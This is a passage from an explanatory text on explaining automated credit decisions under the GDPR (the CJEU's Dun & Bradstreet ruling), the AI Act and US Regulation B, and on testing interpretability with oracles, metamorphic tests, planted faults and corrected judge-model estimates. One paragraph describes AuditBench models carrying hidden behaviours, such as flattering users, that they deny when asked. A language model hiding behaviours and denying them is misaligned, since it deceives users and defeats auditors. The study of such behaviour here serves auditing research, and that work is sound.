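2. The company challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court. It argued that, because of a trade secret, it didn't have to tell her more than it already had.
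3. In October 2019, that court ruled against the company. Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". The court found that this did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.
4. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so. It considered the company's explanation sufficient, although the company had told CK nothing new since the ruling.
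5. CK took the city to the Administrative Court of Vienna, which asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

The Vienna court had also noticed that the information CK received described her credit standing as very good, even though the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The explanation was too vague, and it may also have described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

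An expert appointed by the Vienna court said the company should disclose at least the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could verify this information.

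### Neither a formula nor a vague summary

The CJEU held that CK could require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. It did not adopt the expert's list as the standard. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her personal data the company used. A company has to explain its calculation even when it is complicated.

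The judges began with the word "meaningful", which has different senses in the official translations of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words mean "useful", the Romanian one means "relevant", and the English and German ones can also mean "easy to understand". The CJEU treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation that is easy to understand but useless would not be enough. It also considered the information's main purpose, which is to let people contest a decision. They can't do this effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

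By this standard, a company can't meet its duty merely by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. Suppose Ana's bank uses the formula from the earlier example:

total = 4 − 0.1 × (debts as a percentage of income) − 1 × (missed payments) + 0.5 × (years in job)

The bank approves applicants with a total above zero, and Ana's total is −1.5. The formula is complete, faithful and much simpler than most credit models. But many participants in Slack and colleagues' experiment made mistakes with this kind of formula.

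"Equal weighting" has the opposite fault. If Dun & Bradstreet weighted everyone's data the same way, the sentence would be just as true of a customer with an excellent score. CK couldn't learn from it which of her details had counted against her, or find anything specific to contest.

As a middle course, the CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. With the formula above, the bank could write to Ana: "We would have approved your application if your debts had been below 40 percent of your income, or if you had been in your job for more than five years. Without the missed payment, we would still have refused it." Ana could understand this without doing arithmetic.

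The Vienna court may find such a statement adequate, but the judgment doesn't make this a general rule. Nor does it specify how many changes a company must describe or how it should choose them. With three inputs, the bank can cover them all, but a model with 200 inputs has too many combinations for a letter. Some changes are also impossible to make. The expert's examples of CK's data included her date of birth and sex. If the company told her that it would have rated her creditworthy had she been ten years older, she couldn't act on this, but she might want to contest it.

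Trade secrets don't automatically override the right to an explanation. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data has to give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access if disclosure would compromise a business or trade secret. An authority could therefore examine the whole formula while CK received only a short explanation.

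### Two readers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has further requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as the leasing industry association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

*Article 13*, which the website RGPD reproduces, concerns the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If the bank buys its loan model from a software company, the company must make the model transparent enough for the bank to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The company must also supply correct and complete instructions that the bank can understand. According to Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 72*, part of the Act's introduction, deployers should be able to understand how the system works and its strengths and limitations. A code such as "x7 < 5" might be acceptable here if the instructions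 define it, though it would be useless in a letter to Ana.

*Article 86*, also on RGPD's website, could let Ana, as the person affected, require the bank to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of the system's output, so it could help her if a loan officer made the final decision. The right in the CK case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing.

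It isn't clear how much Article 86 adds. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, people can't use it where another EU law already gives them this right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that the article's practical effect may be limited because the GDPR already gives people a similar right. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86(1) doesn't state this purpose, but a court could interpret "meaningful" as the CJEU did in the CK case.

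The two articles also have different starting dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 13 for credit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers only parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX (Prighter, *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*). FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, so Article 86 has formally applied since then.

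Ana may still be unable to use it. Under the amending regulation, Chapter III of the AI Act applies to high-risk credit systems from 2 December 2027. The Act covers those already on the market or in service before that date only if their design changes significantly from then on. Read literally, this exempts the bank's existing model from Article 86 as well as Article 13. The regulation also postpones the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A court could read these provisions differently, but for now the GDPR gives Ana a firmer basis for demanding an explanation.

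### Specific reasons in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) summarised them in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022):

- The lender must state the principal reasons. It isn't enough to write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.
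- The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If none of the reasons on a sample form is the real one, the lender can't just tick the closest.
- The lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The official example is "age of automobile".
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

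If the decision tree refused Ana credit, "debts too high for your income" and "too little time in your current job" would probably be enough explanation under the first law. The letter wouldn't have to mention the limits of 40 percent and five years or describe how the tree combines the two questions. The GDPR requires more explanation of the procedure, but both laws require the stated reasons to be the real ones.

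Another American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that use a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five in some cases. According to the circular, disclosing these factors doesn't replace giving the reasons for a refusal. The factors explain only the score, and the lender may also have considered things that the score left out.

The circular was mainly about complex algorithms. The CFPB held that lenders may not use an algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In a footnote, it added that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of post-hoc explanations, which only approximate a model. It warned that this may be impossible with less interpretable models.

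The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, together with a 2023 circular on the sample forms, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The official interpretations of Regulation B, the source of several of the rules above, are not on the list, and withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal a statute or a regulation. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, the CFPB reasoned that even lawful guidance should return only if necessary to reduce compliance burdens. The withdrawal therefore doesn't show that the CFPB now thinks lenders with complex models may give inaccurate reasons.

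Since February 2025, the CFPB has dismissed most of its enforcement actions, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* (2026). Courts also interpret the duty to give reasons, and the circular quoted federal appeals court rulings from 1983 and 2004.

The table compares the four rules.

| Rule | Reader | What the reader must get | Standard | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
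| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person assessed | The procedure and principles applied to her data | Accurate, concise and intelligible enough to contest the decision | Data protection authorities and courts |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | A transparent system and instructions | Staff can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Market surveillance authorities |
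| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Clear and meaningful | Market surveillance authorities, which receive complaints |
| Regulation B | The refused applicant | The principal reasons | Specific, and the factors actually used | Regulators and courts |

### What a program could check

A program can easily check whether a letter contains a reason and whether it relies on phrases that Regulation B rules out, such as "did not achieve a qualifying score". With access to the model, it can also check whether the reason is true. It can test separately whether the model used the facts in the letter and whether the change described would have reversed the decision. The table applies both checks to four statements the bank could make about Ana's result from the decision tree.

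| "We would have approved your application if…" | Did the tree use every fact mentioned? | Would the change reverse the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| "…you had not missed a payment." | No | No |
| "…your debts had been 35 percent of your income." | Yes | No |
| "…you had been in your job for five years." | Yes | Yes |
| "…your debts had been 35 percent and you had not missed a payment." | No | Yes |

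The second statement shows why the program can't identify the reasons for a refusal by changing only one fact at a time. Ana's debts mattered, even though lowering them alone wouldn't have helped her. The fourth statement is true, but it wrongly suggests that the missed payment counted against her. The third passes both checks but doesn't mention her debts, which the letter would have to include to show her which data the bank used.

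These checks resemble counterfactual simulatability, but the program tests the statement itself instead of a reader's predictions. The second check works equally well on a large network, because the tester only has to change the input and run the network again. The first is much harder, because changing the inputs can disprove an account of a network's reasoning but not prove it.

The program also has to test the model used for the decision. If an auditor had tested Dun & Bradstreet's explanation on a calculation that did weight CK's data equally, the explanation could have passed, although the refusal apparently came from a different result. The CJEU held that if the two results differed, the company had to explain how it had reached the actual one. An auditor therefore needs a record of the model version, the data and the output from the day of the decision. With that record, a program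 could easily flag a customer whose disclosed score was very good but whose application had failed. It couldn't determine whether the cause was a second model, an error or a decision by the phone operator.

### What needs human or legal judgement

A program can calculate how much each factor contributed to a refusal, but someone has to decide what to compare the applicant with. Suppose the bank uses the formula and compares Ana with a typical approved applicant, who has debts of 30 percent, no missed payments and eight years in the job. Ana loses 3 points for her time in the job, 2.5 for her debts and 1 for the missed payment. If the bank instead compares her with a typical applicant overall, who has debts of 35 percent, one missed payment and three years in the job, she loses 2 points for her debts, 0.5 for her time in the job and none for the missed payment. The main reason changes from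 her time in the job to her debts. Both calculations are correct, so the model alone can't determine which reasons are "principal".

The data may also be wrong. The program can confirm that the tree would have approved Ana after five years in her job, but it may have no record that she has worked there for six. Ana would notice the mistake if the letter stated the figure the bank had used. The CJEU pointed out that the GDPR gives people a separate right of access to their data so that they can check whether the data are correct.

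It is even harder to check automatically whether Ana can understand the letter. A program could flag "x7 < 5", and a judge model could flag long sentences or technical terms. But suppose Ana was promoted two years ago after four years with the same employer. The letter says she needed "five years in the same job", which seems clear, yet she can't tell whether the promotion restarted the count. If it shouldn't have, she has grounds to contest the refusal. The bank is more likely to find this ambiguity by asking applicants to apply the letter to their own circumstances than by having a program rate its wording.

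The bank could turn this into a numerical test by setting a minimum share of applicants who must answer correctly. The result would be useful evidence, but a court could still find that the letter Ana received was inadequate.

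## How to build a test that a model can fail

A court judges an explanation after someone has complained about it. A developer who wants to find violations earlier needs a test, and has to decide before running it which results count as a failure.

### From a requirement to a test

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines explainability relative to a system, a group of readers, a context and a thing to be explained. It also requires explanations to be correct and to measurably help any member of the group. Taken literally, this means a bank would violate the requirement if its explanation left even one applicant confused, so in practice a requirement needs a threshold, such as helping 80 percent of applicants.

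*From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) presents a guideline for such requirements and a tool in which a language model drafts them. One draft called for explanations that would make the interface of a mathematics app "easier to understand". It didn't specify which parts of the interface were hard, when the explanations should appear or how to check whether they had worked. Of all the tool's drafts, developers rated this one the least helpful for implementation.

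Obaidi and colleagues call a requirement verifiable if objective criteria or tests can show whether a system meets it. A verifiable requirement can still be a bad one: "Refusal letters must have at most 60 words" is easy to check, but Ana's false letter meets it. The guideline leaves out correctness because nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a requirement matches what readers need.

Suppose the bank answers complaints with a language model, and its engineers investigate mistakes by looking at features from a sparse autoencoder. The bank decides that at most 20 percent of the features may be unreadable. (This case and all its numbers are invented.) To test this, it has to settle the following:

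| Part of the test | The bank's choice |
|---|---|
| Reader | Engineers who did not build the autoencoder |
| Task | Find the intruder among five texts, four of which activate the feature |
| Object tested | All 10,000 features of one autoencoder, for one recorded version of the model |
| Threshold | A feature is unreadable if engineers would find the intruder less than 60 percent of the time. At most 20 percent of features may be unreadable |
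| Sample | 200 features, with texts from real complaints |
| Oracle | The recorded activations, which determine the intruder, and the engineers' answers, which determine whether the feature is readable |

The bank may want a judge model to replace the engineers for most features. According to *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of language models in software testing, a verdict is only as trustworthy as the source of its authority. The judge's authority comes from the engineers, so the bank can rely on it only as far as its verdicts match theirs.

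### Where a definition serves as the oracle

Fairness is easier to test than interpretability. *Fairness Testing* (2017) describes Themis, a program that measures discrimination by comparing a system's outputs for different inputs. It could, for example, generate 1,000 random loan applicants, change only their sex, and count how many decisions change. If 30 change, the rate is 3 percent, and the system fails a test with a limit of 1 percent. The test doesn't require knowing which applicants deserved a loan. Aequitas, a later program described by Zhang and colleagues, searches for inputs that reveal discrimination and then retrains the model to reduce it.

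*Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) points out that testing a model for fairness can find counterexamples but can't establish that none exist. Likewise, a model that passes an interpretability test may still have violations that the test didn't find.

Testers can sometimes check a model that explains decisions against exact answers too. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) tests language models that explain decisions in environments with known rules. A model checker, a program that works out the exact consequences of such rules, calculates the best action in each situation, and the tester compares the language model's answers with these results. A language model must get these facts right to give well-founded explanations, but it may get them right and still explain them badly. The method needs a complete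 description of the environment, which a bank, for example, doesn't have for its customers.

### Judging whether a prediction had sensible reasons

Software engineers have tried to automate a judgement closer to interpretability, which is whether a model made a correct prediction for sensible reasons. In a well-known example, a model sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 percent accuracy, but some predictions depended on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes TOWER, a program built to detect such cases, and calls its rule a trustworthiness oracle.

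TOWER uses LIME to list the words that contributed most to a prediction. It then uses word vectors to measure how closely each word relates to the name of the predicted class, and outputs "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" or "undefined".

To choose TOWER's settings without human labels, the researchers trained about 1,600 models, many of them on deliberately damaged data. They picked the settings with which TOWER's level of trust fell most steeply as the damage increased. They based this choice on one kind of damage, in which they added a random sentence to the end of every text in a category as a false clue.

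These settings worked badly on ordinary models. Three of the researchers labelled 328 predictions and found 21 untrustworthy. TOWER flagged about ten of those 21, but only 14 percent of all the predictions it flagged were untrustworthy. Many errors involved the classes "positive" and "negative", whose names are so general that few words are clearly related to them.

Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, addressed this with a successor called TOKI, which expands each class name into a list of keywords:

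1. TOKI collects the words that LIME lists for correct predictions on the training data.
2. It groups words with similar vectors and keeps the groups closest to the class name. For the class "computer", this can bring in "extension" through its connection with "file".
3. For a new prediction, it counts each listed word as related if the most similar word in the collection is a keyword.
4. It calls the prediction trustworthy if the related words have at least as much total importance as the unrelated ones.

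Suppose a model classifies a complaint as "mortgage", and LIME gives "repayment" an importance of 0.30, "lender" 0.10 and "regards" 0.25. The words related to mortgages, "repayment" and "lender", total 0.40, so TOKI accepts the prediction.

The table compares TOKI's verdicts with human labels. Because most predictions were trustworthy, it also shows the accuracy of a program that calls every prediction trustworthy.

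| Texts | Predictions | Untrustworthy | TOKI's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "trustworthy" | Untrustworthy predictions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroups | 358 | 47 | 93% | 87% | 64% |
| Mental health posts | 1,945 | 739 | 88% | 62% | 78% |
| Hate speech | 3,306 | 304 | 93% | 91% | 66% |
| Software issues | 2,232 | 45 | 96% | 98% | 69% |
| New collection | 245 | 19 | 92% | 92% | 74% |

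On the new collection, TOKI is no more accurate than a program that never finds a violation. But it caught 14 of the 19 untrustworthy predictions, with about 14 false alarms. It is therefore useful for choosing which predictions a person should check, but not for making the final judgment.

The agreement may be somewhat too high, because Tung and colleagues chose one of TOKI's main settings using the same benchmark. For the mental health posts and hate speech, they also derived the labels by comparing LIME's words with words that people had marked, instead of asking people about each prediction. More fundamentally, TOKI assesses plausibility, so if the model relied on "regards" but LIME didn't list it, TOKI would approve the prediction based on words the model hadn't relied on.

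### Explanations that should change and explanations that should not

Metamorphic tests can check faithfulness without human labels. The tester changes an input and checks whether the explanation and the model still fit together.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) used five such relations to test SHAP and LIME on models that predict house prices and wine quality. One relation is that changing an input with high stated importance should move the prediction more than an equal change to an input with low stated importance. In tests comparing the top-ranked and bottom-ranked inputs, this relation was violated 6 percent of the time for house prices with either method, and for wine 26 percent of the time with SHAP and 20 percent with LIME.

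They also compared the full rankings with the effects of changing each input. The average rank correlation was between 0.29 and 0.71, compared with about zero for random importance scores, so the explanations were informative even for wine. The researchers found a different weakness when they tested another relation. Between 26 and 33 percent of the inputs that the explanations treated as irrelevant noticeably affected the prediction or the explanation when changed.

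A violation doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong, because inputs can work together. An explanation that ranked Ana's debts above her time in the job would violate the first relation, since lowering her debts alone wouldn't reverse the refusal. But her debts still mattered to the decision. Spieker and colleagues therefore treat a violation as a reason to investigate.

Other tests check that an explanation stays the same. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) adds an input that closely follows the model's output but has no effect on it. For example, the bank could add a "folder colour" to its records, green for everyone the model approves and red for everyone it refuses. The model never uses the colour, so an explanation that gives it any importance is wrong. A violation of this test is much stronger evidence of a fault, because the tester knows that the input had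 no effect on the output.

### Planting a fault

A tester can also build a fault into a model and see whether an explanation method or a human reader finds it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with networks that estimate a child's stage of development from X-rays of the hand:

1. They pasted a hospital's tag onto every training image of a child before puberty, then trained a network on these images.
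2. They checked that the network relied on the tag by adding it to images that the network had put in other age groups. If more than 85 percent switched to "before puberty", the fault was present.
3. They trained a normal network for comparison, for which fewer than 10 percent could switch.
4. They compared the explanations of the two networks. A good method should point to the tag only for the network that relies on it.

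Without the normal network, a method that always pointed to the tag would get a perfect score. Heat maps revealed the tag when the tester knew about it and used images that contained it. But they sometimes also suggested that the normal network relied on a planted signal, and they were worse at revealing a blurred background than a visible tag.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend models that recognise dog breeds. Some of the models had planted faults. Without a warning about the faults, none of the three kinds of explanation helped people detect them. With a warning, one kind helped, but only for visible faults. That kind measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names. A planted fault that the tester knows about can therefore make an explanation method look much more useful than it would be to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

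Researchers now plant faults in language models too. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, which the models don't admit to when asked. But planting doesn't always work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models, and only seven showed their behaviour in more than half of the responses to relevant prompts and clearly more often than an ordinary model. If an auditor found nothing in one of the other six, that might have been the correct result.

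Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps find implanted behaviours would help as much with natural ones. TOWER's settings, for example, worked on planted clues but failed on ordinary predictions.

### A result exactly at the limit

In the bank's invented case, the judge model flags 25 percent of the 10,000 features as unreadable. That looks like a violation, since the limit is 20 percent. But the engineers have also checked 100 readable and 100 unreadable features, and found that the judge catches 85 percent of the unreadable ones and clears 90 percent of the readable ones. If θ is the true share of unreadable features, the judge flags 85 percent of that share and, by mistake, 10 percent of the rest:

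0.25 = 0.85 × θ + 0.10 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (0.25 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It puts the model exactly at the limit. The numbers of features work out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
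|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Readable | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,500 flags, 800 (32 percent) are false alarms. The judge wrongly flags only 10 percent of readable features, but there are four times as many readable features as unreadable ones, so even this small error rate produces many false alarms.

The corrected rate is itself uncertain, because 200 checks give only a rough idea of how often the judge is wrong. Lee and colleagues give a formula for its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error:

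standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here *p* is the flagged share and *n* the number of features the judge assessed. The judge clears a share q₀ of readable features and catches a share q₁ of unreadable ones, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of each that people checked. For the bank, this gives

√(0.000019 + 0.000576 + 0.000051) / 0.75 ≈ 0.034

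or 3.4 percentage points. The usual 95 percent range is about two standard errors either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 27 percent. Running the judge on more features would barely help, since that reduces only the first of the three terms. The largest term comes from the readable features, so checking 150 of those and 50 unreadable ones would reduce the standard error to 3.0 points.

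The engineers could make better use of 200 checks. If they ignored the judge and checked 200 random features, the standard error would be √(0.20 × 0.80 / 200), or 2.8 points. It would be lower still if they checked 100 random flagged features and 100 random unflagged ones. They would expect to find 68 unreadable features in the first group and four in the second, which gives

0.25 × 0.68 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.20

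| How the bank uses 200 human checks | Standard error | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the judge's rate, using 100 readable and 100 unreadable features | 3.4 points | 13 to 27% |
| Check 200 random features and ignore the judge | 2.8 points | 14 to 26% |
| Check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged features | 1.9 points | 16 to 24% |

The correction is more useful when the bank can't have people check the new model and has to use the judge's error rates from an earlier model. The bank can't reuse the finding that 68 percent of flags are right, because that percentage depends on how many features are unreadable. The judge's error rates could stay the same even if the number of unreadable features changes.

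None of these ranges shows whether the model meets the requirement, so the bank needs a rule for unclear results. It could pass a model only if the whole range is below 20 percent, which with 200 checks means an estimate of about 16 percent or less. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. Or it could fail a model only if the whole range is above 20 percent, which puts the burden on whoever objects.

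### Why ten answers cannot settle one feature

So far, the calculation has assumed that the engineers know for certain which features are readable. Suppose they take the intruder test ten times for one feature, with different texts, and are right six times. That is 60 percent, exactly the threshold for a readable feature. The standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 10) ≈ 0.155

or about 15 points. A feature whose intruder they would find only 45 percent of the time in the long run would still get at least six right answers out of ten about 26 percent of the time. One at exactly 60 percent would get fewer than six about 37 percent of the time.

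Reducing the standard error to five percentage points takes 96 answers per feature. For 200 features, that is 19,200 answers, or 160 hours of work at 30 seconds each. The bank can save some of this time by stopping early on clear cases. If the engineers find the intruder at most once in ten attempts, the feature is almost certainly unreadable, because they would do that badly less than 0.2 percent of the time if their true success rate were 60 percent.

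The bank could also change the requirement to an average, such as finding the intruder 70 percent of the time across all features. Ten answers on each of 200 random features would estimate this average with a standard error of at most 3.5 points, though ten answers are too few to judge most features individually. But the average could hide a large group of features that nobody understands.

### Dividing the work between people and the judge

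The judge should screen all 10,000 features, since people can't. Before relying on it, the bank can run the negative controls used for features inside language models and plant some faults, for example by mixing the texts of several unrelated features and presenting them as one. A judge that rates these mixtures as readable isn't good enough to use. A judge that catches them may still catch fewer than 85 percent of real unreadable features, which may be less obvious.

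Engineers should then check random samples of both flagged and unflagged features. If they checked only the flagged ones, they would confirm 1,700 unreadable features, report a rate of 17 percent and pass the model, missing the other 300. The result depends heavily on the unflagged sample, where finding eight unreadable features instead of four would raise the estimate from 20 to 23 percent. They should also check any flagged feature before discarding it or reporting it as a fault, because about a third of the flags are wrong.

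The bank has to repeat the human checks when the model, the judge or the preparation of the texts changes. Suppose the judge also flags 25 percent of the next model's features, but now catches only 70 percent of the unreadable ones. The old error rates would give a corrected rate of 20 percent. With the new detection rate, the correct result is (0.25 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 25 percent, a clear violation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies such differences as the main risk of sharing one set of human checks between models, and warns that corrections can become unstable when the set is small. The checks should use features that nobody used to write the judge's instructions, or the judge will seem more accurate than it is.

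### What the bank's test would miss

The test measures whether engineers can recognise a feature's pattern, not whether the feature has any influence on the model's answers.

The autoencoder may also leave out part of the model's activity. If the model treats complaints from one neighbourhood differently and no feature represents this, the engineers would not find it even if all 10,000 features were readable. The bank would need a separate test for missing information, similar to the leakage measures used for concept bottleneck models.

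A limit of 20 percent also gives every feature equal weight. The unreadable features might include every one that matters for fraud complaints. The bank could set a separate limit for fraud-related features, but a sample of 200 would contain only a few, so the bank would have to check more of them.

Finally, a pass applies only to the engineers and complaints in the test, not to other readers or later complaints.
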